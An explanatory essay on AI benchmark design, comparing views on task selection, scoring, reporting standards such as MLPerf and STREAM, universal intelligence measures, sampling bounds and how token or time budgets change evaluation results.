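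The experts' judgments were also fairly noisy. Two of them coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but coding errors are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical testing. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, which include some of the most influential ones.

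Bean and colleagues ask benchmark builders to do eight things: define what they are measuring, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics when comparing models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They illustrate the advice on representative items with the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

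They then apply the advice to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although models did noticeably worse on similar new questions, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also test reading and arithmetic. The same score needs more evidence behind it to support this broader claim.

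This advice is general, but following it will produce different benchmarks for different purposes. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues tried to identify which choices can be turned into general rules. After reviewing the literature and interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers, they drew up 46 criteria on which there was agreement, such as publishing the evaluation code and reporting how a random guesser would score. They left out choices that depend on context, including whether to test general or specific skills and whether to keep replacing the items. They concede that builders could gain points by meeting the easy criteria, and that a high total does not show that a benchmark suits a particular use.

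### Rules that make results comparable

Some researchers take a middle position, that shared rules can be worth having even if other rules would have been just as good. The best example is MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measure how fast a computer system can train or run AI models. An earlier competition, DAWNBench, let entrants change almost anything as long as the trained model reached a set accuracy. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* that this freedom made it hard to compare hardware fairly, because a fast result could come from a better chip or a cleverer training method.

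Requiring everyone to run identical code would also have favoured machines of a particular size, because it would have fixed the batch size, the number of examples processed at once. Large systems work best with large batches, but training then takes more computation. ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, needed about 64 passes through its data with batches of about 4,000 images and could need more than 80 with batches of about 16,000.

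MLPerf's solution was to have two divisions, Closed and Open. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the Closed division as an "apples-to-apples" comparison, in which entrants must use the same model as the official reference version. In the Open division, they may retrain the model or use a different one. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), which covers small devices, adds that open entries must document how they differ from the reference. Open entries use the same test data but don't have to reach the accuracy threshold.

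Many of the rules in MLPerf's closed division are openly conventions. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) points out that there is no neutral way to time input preparation, since a device with a built-in camera can deliver images in an ideal format and a system that receives them from the internet can't. MLPerf therefore leaves preparation out of the timing. It also forbids systems from storing and reusing answers, although real translation services do so for common requests such as "I love you". Reusing answers helps much more in some applications than in others, and a large system could store the whole test.

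The accuracy threshold is another convention. Most entries must reach at least 99% of the reference model's accuracy, so if the reference scores 76.46%, an entry needs at least 75.70%. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* acknowledges that the right trade-off depends on the use. Giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for sorting cat photos but much less so for detecting pedestrians. But if every entrant chose its own trade-off, the systems' speeds would not be comparable.

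The rules also allow for different purposes. MLPerf Inference has four scenarios, each with its own metric. For a phone that handles one request at a time, for example, the metric is the time within which 90% of requests finish. For a website, it is the number of requests per second the system can handle while answering almost all of them on time. For a photo collection that a computer can process overnight, only the total speed matters.

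MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares an open result with a closed one to say why the open result would not qualify as closed. Companies may combine results into one score, but they can't present it as official. MLCommons can enforce the rules by ordering violators to take material down within three business days and by barring them from future rounds. The scheme was still running on 16 November 2026, when Koparkar reported NVIDIA's results from the latest round in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*.

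A capability benchmark can't copy all of MLPerf's approach. MLPerf can hold the model and its accuracy nearly constant because it measures speed, whereas a capability benchmark measures the model's performance. A capability benchmark can still standardise the test conditions, as ARC Prize does with its plain harness.

Other shared rules cover only what evaluators report. STREAM is a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues refined its 28 criteria with help from 23 experts. They cover, among other things, which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's best performance and what result would have changed their conclusion. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Evaluators may leave out dangerous details if they show those details to an independent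 body that vouches for them.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) cover AI evaluation more broadly in *Evaluation Cards*. They narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, then extracted 730 separate recommendations and sorted them into five groups: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. The resulting cards show readers what is missing from a published result, but have no grades or pass marks.

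To see how much was missing, Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results. They found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the limit on output length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sample size. The results also came from existing databases and leaderboards, so some missing settings may be documented elsewhere. But a reader who relies on these public records usually can't find out why two scores differ.

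### What the freedom to choose costs

Critics of deciding benchmark by benchmark worry that it lets developers choose whatever design makes them look good. In the invented test, the maker of model M could declare that most real work consists of short tasks and build a test with more than two-thirds short items. McCaslin and colleagues cite real cases in which companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared a new model with competitors' outdated scores.

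The usual reply is that evaluators should commit to their choices in advance. If M's maker has to publish M's purpose, its weights and the evidence relating it to real work before the test, a convenient choice is easier to challenge. STREAM asks evaluators to say whether they set their thresholds before or after seeing the results. Committing in advance should help, but few evaluators seem to do it. Reuel and colleagues' cards have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the cards' sources may not record such links. A general scale would not remove the temptation to make convenient choices either, because someone still selects its benchmarks.

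Another worry is that separately designed tests produce results that nobody can compare. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows that this can happen even between two versions of one test. METR revised the tasks behind its time horizon, and seven systems had results on both versions. Costa fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β · log₂(old horizon).

The estimate of β was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If β were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same amount, and old results would be easy to convert. At the estimated value, a horizon that doubles on the old version grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a forecaster who simply joined the two series would get the rate of progress wrong.

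Supporters of local design can reply that most decisions don't require such comparisons. A hospital choosing between two models only needs to run both on its own test, however that test relates to others. Forecasters and regulators do need a longer record, and for them Costa recommends running a planned set of systems on both the old test and the new one. Costa estimates that an evaluator would need about 31 systems to reliably detect a 10% departure from β = 1, and only seven are available here. The Epoch index depends on the same kind of overlap, so this difficulty affects general scales too.

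A different objection to the reporting standards is that disclosure does not fix a bad choice. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, provided it contains enough information for outsiders to notice. Disclosure worked for HELM's bias metric, because its builders had described the word lists and the equal split clearly enough for Liu and colleagues to question them. Disclosure is much less useful when nobody checks, and the share of scores with only one source suggests that this is normal. MLPerf's rules are stronger here because MLCommons reviews the official results and can penalise offenders.

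### Where the three views part

An evaluator doesn't have to take the same side on every choice. For example, they could use a statistical model to set the weights of different benchmarks and still want each buyer to choose the human baseline. The question that separates the three views is different for each of the five choices.

| Choice and point in dispute | One general method | Each benchmark's purpose | Shared rules |
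|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks:** does a capability have a task class that is the same for every user? | Yes, and broad sampling or ratings of demands can describe it | No, the intended use defines the class | Builders may choose the class but must define it and explain how they sampled it |
| **Budget:** is there a standard amount of time, money and help? | A standard budget, or results at several budgets, can serve everyone | The limits that users face in practice should set it | Everyone runs under one fixed budget, and freer entries appear separately |
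| **Contamination:** when does prior exposure spoil a result? | Pooling many benchmarks limits the damage from any one leak | It depends on whether recalling an answer counts as part of the capability | Everyone faces the same hidden items and the same checks |
| **Scoring:** who sets the weights? | The pattern of results across models and benchmarks | The user, according to what each kind of mistake costs | Evaluators publish the separate results in a fixed form, and users combine them |
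| **Baseline:** what makes a score high or low? | Its position on a common scale of ability or difficulty | The performance of the person or system that the model would replace or assist | Any suitable reference, if the report describes it fully |

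## Which tasks stand for the capability

A task class that suits every user can't depend on what any particular user needs. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure that covers every task a computer could generate. Including every task is meant to remove the need to choose among them, but the measure still depends on a choice. Most benchmarks are far less ambitious and draw their tasks from a list of occupations, freelance jobs, programs or mathematical problems, and that list determines what the score can mean.

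### Every task a computer could set

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, test or problem fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one.

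The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, a rule that picks the next action (or gives probabilities for it) after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each **μ** is one of them.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
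- **K(μ)** is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Program lengths depend on the computer, so Legg and Hutter fix one, the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An environment described by a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one described by a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores little for playing it well and almost nothing for anything else. A crude learner that only records which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it gets some reward in many simple environments.

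Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't have equal positive weights that add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best one. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 58, since a certain fourth-degree polynomial produces all five numbers, but the examiner will only accept 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes defining intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. A buyer whose own work is complicated could make the more practical objection that a measure that gives simple environments most of the weight is of little use for judging performance on that work.

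The measure is also impossible to compute exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine can greatly change an environment's weight, although Legg and Hutter expected it to matter little. Any universal computer can run another's programs with a fixed translation program, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest description of an environment by at most the length of the translator. They thought this would be small for reasonable machines. But each bit added to the description halves the environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

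This does limited harm to pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a different machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. An agent that acts is worse off, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start with AIXI, the agent that maximises expected reward under the universal weights for some reference machine. By definition, it has the highest possible score on that machine's measure. One can then construct an environment that gives no reward, ever, if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward if it starts with any other. This environment gets 99.9% of the weight, and all environments share the remaining 0.1% in the old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the new measure is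 as universal as the old one. But AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

The same trick can also raise a score. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured strategy and permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from it.

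These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Their result shows that the formula can't rule out bad machines, not that all machines are equally good, so someone has to rule out the bad ones on other grounds. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find a natural machine by comparing how easily machines simulate one another, but the averaging he relied on has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translation to and from a trusted machine, but someone still has to choose that machine.

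### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

An evaluator can't avoid choosing which tasks matter by giving every possible problem the same weight, even when the number of problems is finite and equal weighting is feasible. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning shows that, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. Suppose a system faces three new yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible answer keys, and each of the system's answers is right in exactly four of them. If all eight keys are equally likely, any set of answers gets 1.5 right on average. Experience with earlier questions doesn't help, because every way of continuing the pattern is as likely as every other.

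"More capable across all possible tasks" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks count for more. Almost all the answer keys in the theorem's average are patternless and useless to any employer or examiner, so the theorem doesn't imply that systems are equally good at the tasks people actually set. It also doesn't rule out general ability. It has no bearing on the correlation between benchmark scores that makes the Epoch index possible, because those benchmarks' tasks have a great deal of structure in common. The theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence either, because that measure weights tasks unequally.

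### How many items a class needs

After choosing a task class, an evaluator must work out how many items it takes to represent it. Wu and colleagues consider a class of m environments, each a setting with its own mix of items, such as 44 occupations. The evaluator wants to know the system's failure rate in each environment to within ε.

If the environments have nothing in common, this takes on the order of m/ε² tests. For 44 occupations and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 44/0.05² = 17,600. Halving the margin quadruples the number to 70,400. An average over all the occupations would need only about 1/ε², or 400. (All these figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the cost grows and not the exact number of tests.)

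To prove that fewer tests won't suffice, Wu and colleagues imagine a system whose failure rate in each environment is either slightly above or slightly below one half, decided by a separate coin toss for each environment. Telling the two apart takes about 1/ε² tests in that environment, and tests in the other environments give no information about it. Looking only for the worst environment doesn't reduce the number of tests, because the evaluator doesn't know which one it is. Real models are probably more predictable than this, since one that does well in accounting is likely to do well in auditing. But an evaluator who relies on that is assuming something the tests haven't established.

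The cost falls sharply when the same items occur in many environments. The evaluator can then draw items from one shared pool and reuse each result for every environment, giving it more weight where that item is more common. This takes on the order of

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

tests, where δ is the acceptable chance that some estimate is off by more than ε. V measures how badly the best possible pool fits the environments. For a pool in which items occur with frequency q and an environment in which they occur with frequency p, the misfit is the average of (p/q − 1)² over the pool. V is the misfit of the worst-fitting environment, for the pool that makes this as small as possible.

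Suppose each environment uses half the items in the pool, all equally often. For those items p/q is 2, and for the others it is 0, so the misfit is 1. With δ and ε both at 0.05, a thousand such environments take about 7,900 tests, compared with 400,000 if the environments were unrelated. If no two environments shared any items, V would be about as large as m and this reduction would disappear. The logarithm remains even when the overlap is good, because a few of the thousand estimates are likely to be wrong by chance. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the logarithm.

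The saving requires no assumptions about the model, but the evaluator has to draw items at random and know how often each one occurs in every environment. Few builders meet these conditions, since most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported no random sampling.

### Why no number of tests can certify a rule

A stricter claim is that a system gets every sum right. There are 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, sums of two numbers that each fit into 32 bits (at most about 4.3 billion). A system that gets a million test sums right has been tested on only a tiny fraction of them.

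Wu and colleagues compare two systems that could have produced this result. One is perfect, and the other fails only on a single unbroken block of items at a random place in the list. If the block contains 4.6 trillion sums, a million tests miss it at least three times out of four, and the two systems then give identical answers. In general, if T is the number of tests and T(2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the number of items, no evaluator can reliably estimate the number of errors to within M. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. Knowing that the system is fairly simple doesn't help either, because the flawed system only has to check whether an item lies between two fixed values.

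How much this matters depends on the claim. Those 4.6 trillion wrong sums are only one in four million of the total, so a million correct answers to random sums are excellent evidence that errors are rare. That may be enough for a payroll office, but it isn't enough if an attacker can search for the bad block and choose sums from it.

The result assumes that the evaluator can only put questions to the system and that the flawed system is a real possibility. Knowledge of how the system works could rule out the flawed system. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain bits of the input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, 20 random tests have only about a one in a million chance of missing a wrong one. Nobody has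 a comparable guarantee for how a language model adds.

### Where four benchmarks get their tasks

The theorems of Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows exactly which tasks the class contains. In practice, benchmark builders start from a sampling frame, the list or source they draw tasks from. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) built its frame from statistics on the American economy. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used the freelancing website Upwork. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark built with METR in which models recreate whole programs. FrontierMath, also from Epoch AI, consists of new problems in advanced mathematics.

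| Benchmark | Sampling frame | Tasks | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP | 1,320, of which 220 are public | Manual work, and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with others |
| Remote Labor Index | Upwork's 64 categories of work, of which 23 remain in the test, plus some work found elsewhere | 240 projects, of which 10 are public | Physical work, teamwork, contact with clients, results that take time to judge, most legal work and most writing |
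| MirrorCode | Existing programs that users run by typing commands | 25 programs, of which 22 are public | Programs that need a graphical interface, and projects without an exact specification |
| FrontierMath | New problems by mathematicians, each with one exact answer | About 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in the hardest, Tier 4 | Proofs, and questions that have no single answer to check |

GDPval comes closest to a formal procedure for choosing tasks. In each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They had GPT-4o label each task listed for an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own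 work. These tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

Even this procedure leaves much to judgment. Total pay determines which occupations are included, but each has 30 tasks, so an average over the full set weights them equally. The professionals also chose which pieces of work to turn into tasks, rather than drawing them at random from a working week. Thirty tasks are also few for judging a single occupation. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, or about 22 with only the five public tasks per occupation.

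Mazeika and colleagues rejected O*NET because its categories are too generic. One of its most detailed activities is "Read materials to determine needed actions", which is part of so many jobs that covering it proves very little. Instead, they bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the original briefs and files. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and later discarded most of them. The remaining projects took people 28.9 hours on average and include animations, building plans and video games.

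GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were both meant to measure economically valuable work on a computer, and both compared the AI's output with a professional's. In October 2025, the best model in GDPval equalled or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. The best agent in the Remote Labor Index did so on 2.5% of projects. The models, harnesses and grader instructions differed, but the choice of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval contains a lot of reports, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design and multimedia. "Economically valuable work" is evidently too loose to define a class of tasks, even though both teams took care to base their tasks on real jobs.

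The Remote Labor Index also leaves out content writing, on the grounds that AI could already do many of those projects and they would add little information. This makes sense for tracking progress, but it means the score isn't the share of freelance work that AI can do. If writing made up a tenth of all projects and an agent could do 80% of it, including it would raise a score of 2.5% to about 10%. Leaving out teamwork and contact with clients probably raises the score.

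Neither MirrorCode nor FrontierMath draws its tasks from a list of existing jobs. MirrorCode's builders and a few contributors chose its 25 programs, which include compression tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages. The model must write its own version of each program. It gets the documentation and can run the original any number of times, but can't see the source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden so that a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs.

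*Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that over 70 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a contributor to FrontierMath's Tier 4 explains that its problems were meant to be ones a professional would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Each answer had to be a single exact number, usually a long one, even if the question was abstract. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), two of the 50 Tier 4 problems are public.

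### The pull towards easy marking

FrontierMath's builders require exact numbers as answers because a computer can check them immediately and a system is unlikely to guess them. A contributor credits this rule with making such a large benchmark possible. But much of mathematics consists of finding proofs, which the rule leaves untested. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that it isn't clear how far such benchmarks test reasoning, since a model might reach the right answer by matching patterns or taking shortcuts. For a later benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI also accepts only problems whose solutions a program can verify. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, calls these constraints "admittedly somewhat unnatural".

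Tasks that need human judges are expensive to grade. In GDPval, experts needed over an hour on average to compare the outputs for a single task, and two experts still agreed only 71% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could meet every listed requirement and still be unprofessional, so they instead asked trained people whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Automatic marking can also fail, as with the faulty tests in SWE-bench, but it costs almost nothing to repeat for each new model.

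Using human graders doesn't entirely remove the preference for tasks that are easy to grade. Mazeika and colleagues left out desktop software because they needed to display all the work in a web browser, and search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. In general, benchmark builders tend to prefer tasks with complete instructions and a finished product. METR's time-horizon tasks have much the same features.

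Adding more items of the same kind can't correct for missing tasks. An occupation just qualifies for GDPval if 60% of its tasks are digital. If a model matches professionals on 90% of those, its rate across the whole job could be anywhere from 54%, if it fails at everything else, to 94%, if it succeeds at everything else. Thousands of extra digital tasks would make the 90% more precise without narrowing that range. The missing tasks may well be harder for AI than the ones included. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context, which people at work often have to find out for themselves. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether AI is improving as quickly in areas where success is hard to verify.

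One remedy is to claim less about what a benchmark measures. shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, accepts easily marked tasks as a practical compromise but thinks builders should name their benchmarks accordingly. Burnham similarly argues that a high score on GDPval is good evidence that a model can do self-contained digital tasks, and that people were wrong to treat it as a forecast of automation. His colleague Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main developer, is less comfortable with this approach because it is hard to say which tasks are similar enough for a score to carry over. He admits that in 2020 he would have expected models that did well on questions like GPQA's to change the economy much more than they did.

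Builders can also distort the task class by choosing tasks for their difficulty. shash42 describes a builder who tests a leading model on a pool of items and keeps only the 30% it fails, so that the model's starting score on the benchmark is zero. If the failures were random, a new model of the same ability would score 70% on the remaining items, which would look like a breakthrough. Real failures are partly systematic, so the effect is smaller, but some of the early progress on such a benchmark will not reflect any gain in ability.

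At the other extreme, Epoch AI mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Nobody had to simplify its work for a grader, and the agent has to deal with whatever happens. But results from a single café can't show how often an agent would succeed at running one.

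## How much compute, time and help a model may use

An evaluator must also decide when to stop the model. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, asked an AI agent on a small local computer to build simulation models of power converters from written specifications. They stopped each run once the model had written 115,000 tokens, and only 1 of 48 runs succeeded. In 26 of the runs, the agent submitted an empty template because it used up its tokens before it built anything. When Li and colleagues doubled the cap to 230,000 tokens, 32 of 62 runs succeeded.

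The agent's instructions stated the cap, so being told of a higher cap might by itself have changed how the agent worked. Li and colleagues tested this with four runs in which the instructions still stated a cap of 115,000 tokens but the software allowed 230,000. All four succeeded, compared with 1 of 8 earlier runs on the same two tasks. A commercial model succeeded in all 12 of its runs under the lower cap and never used more than half of it.

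The local agent's success rate was therefore either 2% or 52%, depending on the cap, and neither figure means much unless its cap is reported too. The notation C_T(f, b) includes the budget b, but published scores often omit it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 sources of published results, including company reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

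### What to count

Tokens seem the natural unit for a budget, but evaluators count them in different ways. An agent works in turns, and on each turn its software sends the model the whole record of the run so far. The server caches most of its earlier work on that record, so rereading it takes little compute. In one successful run that Li and colleagues describe, the model wrote 102,000 tokens and read almost 14 million, 97% of them from the cache. The run stayed within a cap of 115,000 written tokens but would have exceeded a cap of 10 million total tokens.

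Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, weight the types of token by their rough expense:

cost = t_in + t_cache/10 + 2 · t_out,

where t_in counts newly read tokens, t_cache those read from the cache and t_out those the model writes. By this formula, the converter run cost about 2 million tokens.

Even weighted tokens are a poor guide to cost. Sonthalia and colleagues had ten models look for a cheap way to label millions of product listings and other texts, each with the same cap of 5 million weighted tokens. The average cost of a run ranged from $0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $29.02 for Claude Opus 5, though some agents may have stopped before the cap. Opus 5 did best, closing 42% of the gap between uninformative answers and perfect ones. GLM 5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, closed 39% for $0.81. Opus 5 leads under the token cap, but a buyer with only a dollar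 per run would probably choose GLM 5.3 Flash.

Many agent benchmarks limit the number of turns instead. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering tasks, allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that models have used about 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and 16 million by turn 250. Five times as many turns allow about 34 times as many tokens because the model has a longer record to read at each later turn. A cap on turns favours models that do more in each turn.

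Users care about time, but time depends partly on the hardware. The local model took 80 minutes to complete the converter run, while a commercial model took 3 minutes. The commercial model wrote only 6,200 tokens and produced them two and a half times as fast. Better chips would narrow the difference in speed but not the difference in token count.

A budget also has to say how many attempts it covers. If an independent check shows when a run has failed, a user can simply try again. With a success rate of p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures for each success, so

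expected cost per solved task = E_pass + ((1 − p)/p) · E_fail,

where E_pass and E_fail are the average costs of a successful and a failed run. Li and colleagues measured these costs in energy. The model gpt-oss-120b had the cheapest runs, typically 8.6 kilojoules each, but it solved only 8 of 111 repair tasks, so each solved task cost 215 kilojoules. Their main local model used several times as much energy per run and still came to only about 96 per solved task, because it succeeded 73% of the time. For the same reason, the higher token cap on the construction tasks turned out to be the cheaper one. A solved task took 5.4 million written tokens under the lower cap, counting all the failures, and 400,000 under the higher one.

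### Why no cut-off is neutral

Suppose models M and N take the invented test four times, each time with a different cap on the tokens they may use per item.

| Token cap per item | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 50 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Model N | 30 | 44 | 54 | 66 |

If N's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the cap between the last two columns, the two curves cross at about 4.6 million tokens, with M ahead at any lower cap and N ahead at any higher one.

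An evaluator who averages each curve over all possible caps, instead of choosing one, must still decide how much each cap counts. For example, the range could extend to 100 million tokens, with both scores staying flat beyond 10 million. If every extra token of budget counts equally, nearly all the weight falls on very large caps, and N wins by 65.5 to 62. If every tenfold increase counts equally, M wins by 60 to 53.

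Whether humans or AI agents score higher can depend on the time limit. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same amount of time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

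### The UK AI Security Institute's curves

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on each of five benchmarks: FrontierMath, TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many disciplines) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a language model marks against doctors' checklists). They added earlier results from two hacking tests. One is a set of 71 separate exercises, run on ten models, and the other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, run on five.

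Each run had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which covered everything the model read or wrote. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the main experiment, the model learned after each submission whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), while in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs at every item in each version. The hacking tests used only the version with feedback.

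For each run i, let s_i be its final credit, which is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 if none was. (On HealthBench it is the best score of any submission.) Let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first earned that credit. At a budget of t tokens, the run counts as

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. If three of five runs succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens, and the other two never do, the curve rises to 20%, 40% and 60% at those three points. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget.

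The curve cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This rule is reasonable when the model gets feedback that its answer was correct, but lenient when it gets no feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

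The next table compares the usual published budget with the large one. The figure after ± is the spread across models.

| Benchmark | Items | Usual budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
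| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains vary by almost as much as their own size, so adding 12 points to an old score would not correct it. With only 12 FrontierMath problems, each is worth more than 8 points, and the average gain there is about one and a half problems.

The gains are also hard to compare because the budgets grew by very different factors. TerminalBench's grew by only 37%, while HealthBench's grew 625-fold. If every tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points on a given benchmark, the gains per tenfold increase are about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. TerminalBench is therefore among the benchmarks where a larger budget helps. Its "usual" budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds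 to the longest time limit on any of its tasks, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes.

To see whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

The growth rate g is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, so a rise of 1 point over the last doubling gives a g of 3.3. Growth counted as weak if g was below 1. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the hacking exercises at 50 million. On the simulated network attack, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million.

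A flat curve can also result from the rules of the test. The software ended a run when another language model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. Almost all unsolved runs on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way, so very few of them used the extra tokens. The gains might have been larger if the software had pushed the models to try something else.

McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks item by item. Newer models solved more items on all six and solved them more reliably on five, but needed fewer tokens for the items they solved on only four. On most of the benchmarks, newer models also scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed cap can hide progress.

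### Resubmitting and starting again

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much a model gained after its first submission within a run. Separately, they compared spending the whole budget on one long run with splitting it into ten short runs, where an item counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded (a pass-at-k metric).

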